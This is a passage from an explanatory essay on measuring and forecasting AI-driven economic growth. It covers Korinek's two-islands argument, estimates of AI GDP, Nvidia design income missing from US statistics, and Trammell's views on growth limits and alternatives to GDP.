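Vollrath thought the point about poor countries was good, and agreed that people may always want better health. But he didn't accept the comparison with the very rich. Jeff Bezos had about 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators, and rich people often buy things like hand-spun suits, which appeal to them because they take so much work to make. Vollrath was sure that productivity would eventually reach a maximum, but was open to it rising 100-fold or 1,000-fold first.

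At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 18 years and a thousandfold rise about 26. On those figures, demand limits how long explosive growth can last more than whether it can happen, though demand would increasingly slow growth along the way.

### Korinek's two islands

Korinek objected to using GDP as the measure. GDP counts final goods, which are goods that people consume or invest. A server farm counts as an investment, but the electricity and maintenance that an AI system uses are mostly intermediate goods, which GDP doesn't count separately. If AI systems drove up the price of energy, real human GDP could even fall.

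He imagined two trading islands. Humans on one sell basic goods such as oil, and AIs on the other sell remarkable services using technology that doubles every year. These services are a small part of what the humans buy, and the humans' own energy keeps getting more expensive, so human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles each year. This can continue indefinitely. Korinek considered an AI take-off alongside a fairly stagnant human economy one of the central scenarios.

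Davidson doesn't answer this point in his notes in the review. In the published report, he mentions it in a footnote as an "intriguing possibility" and keeps GWP as his measure.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to estimate the size of the AI island. They add up US spending on training AI models and revenue from AI services, then subtract the cost of the electricity and labour that the sector brings in from outside. By this measure, AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, up about 145% in a year. They then adjust for quality. The price of getting a given level of performance from AI models fell by about 94% a year, so each dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. With this adjustment and a smaller one for training, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year in both 2024 and 2025.

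That number relies on benchmark scores, which may be a poor measure of economic value, and on a guess that companies split their computing power equally between training models and running them. If all the quality gains had passed straight into final goods, US growth would have been 4 percentage points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat this as an upper bound and don't claim that official growth figures are far off today. They expect a larger effect if AI starts to replace workers broadly, because AI prices might then fall more slowly and AI's growth could show up in GDP quite suddenly.

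### The missing Nvidia income

Official figures can also understate growth by failing to count some of what is produced. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), which Trammell wrote with Isabel Juniewicz, Daniel Carey and Anson Ho, the statistics miss most of the value that Nvidia adds by designing AI chips, so recent US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported.

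Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but foreign contractors make them and foreign firms build them into servers. In a simplified example, Nvidia pays a contractor $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then sells it to an American data center for $50,000.

| | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| US spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
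| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The export goes unrecorded because no chip leaves the United States and nobody pays separately for the design. Statisticians in Taiwan correctly leave Nvidia's profit out of Taiwan's GDP, so it is missing from GWP as well. The profit does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, but that measure has larger errors of its own.

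The 0.3-point figure is an estimate based on Nvidia's US operating income. If that income keeps growing at its recent pace, the gap could reach almost 2 points by the end of 2028. International guidelines already call for counting such sales as exports, though the US took five years to implement the last update of this kind.

Better records would fix the Nvidia gap, but not the problem in Trammell's two-good example, where growth falls to 1.5% even with perfect records.

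### What this means for the 30% threshold

The Nvidia gap is far too small to affect whether the world reaches 30% growth. The problem with new goods is more serious for Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which requires growth of roughly 20–30%. If robots did all human work and people kept moving on to new goods, growth might never get that high, in which case AI wouldn't count as transformative. So even a reliable forecast of 3% growth to 2100 wouldn't rule out AI that transformed the world.

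Faster growth can also come from a change that leaves people worse off. In another of Trammell's examples, food production grows by 5% a year, and then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1%. People are happier, but GDP growth gradually falls towards 1%. Banning the quartets would return growth to 5%, but GDP would stay lower than if nobody had ever played one, even though the economy would be making the same things.

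Trammell's forecast for growth under full automation is extremely wide. Some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so he sees no obvious reason why robots couldn't reproduce at least that fast. His middle 50% range for peak growth runs from 10 times today's rate to a trillion times. He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth below 10 times today's rate. Together these give even odds that growth never exceeds 10 times today's rate, which is roughly Davidson's threshold, though Davidson estimated the chance of reaching it by a deadline.

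Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP. Energy use would show how fast civilization is using up the universe's resources, while GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing. For living standards, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. Their example is Nathan Rothschild, an immensely rich banker who died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed then would have helped him little, but an antibiotic, which had not yet been invented, might have saved his life.
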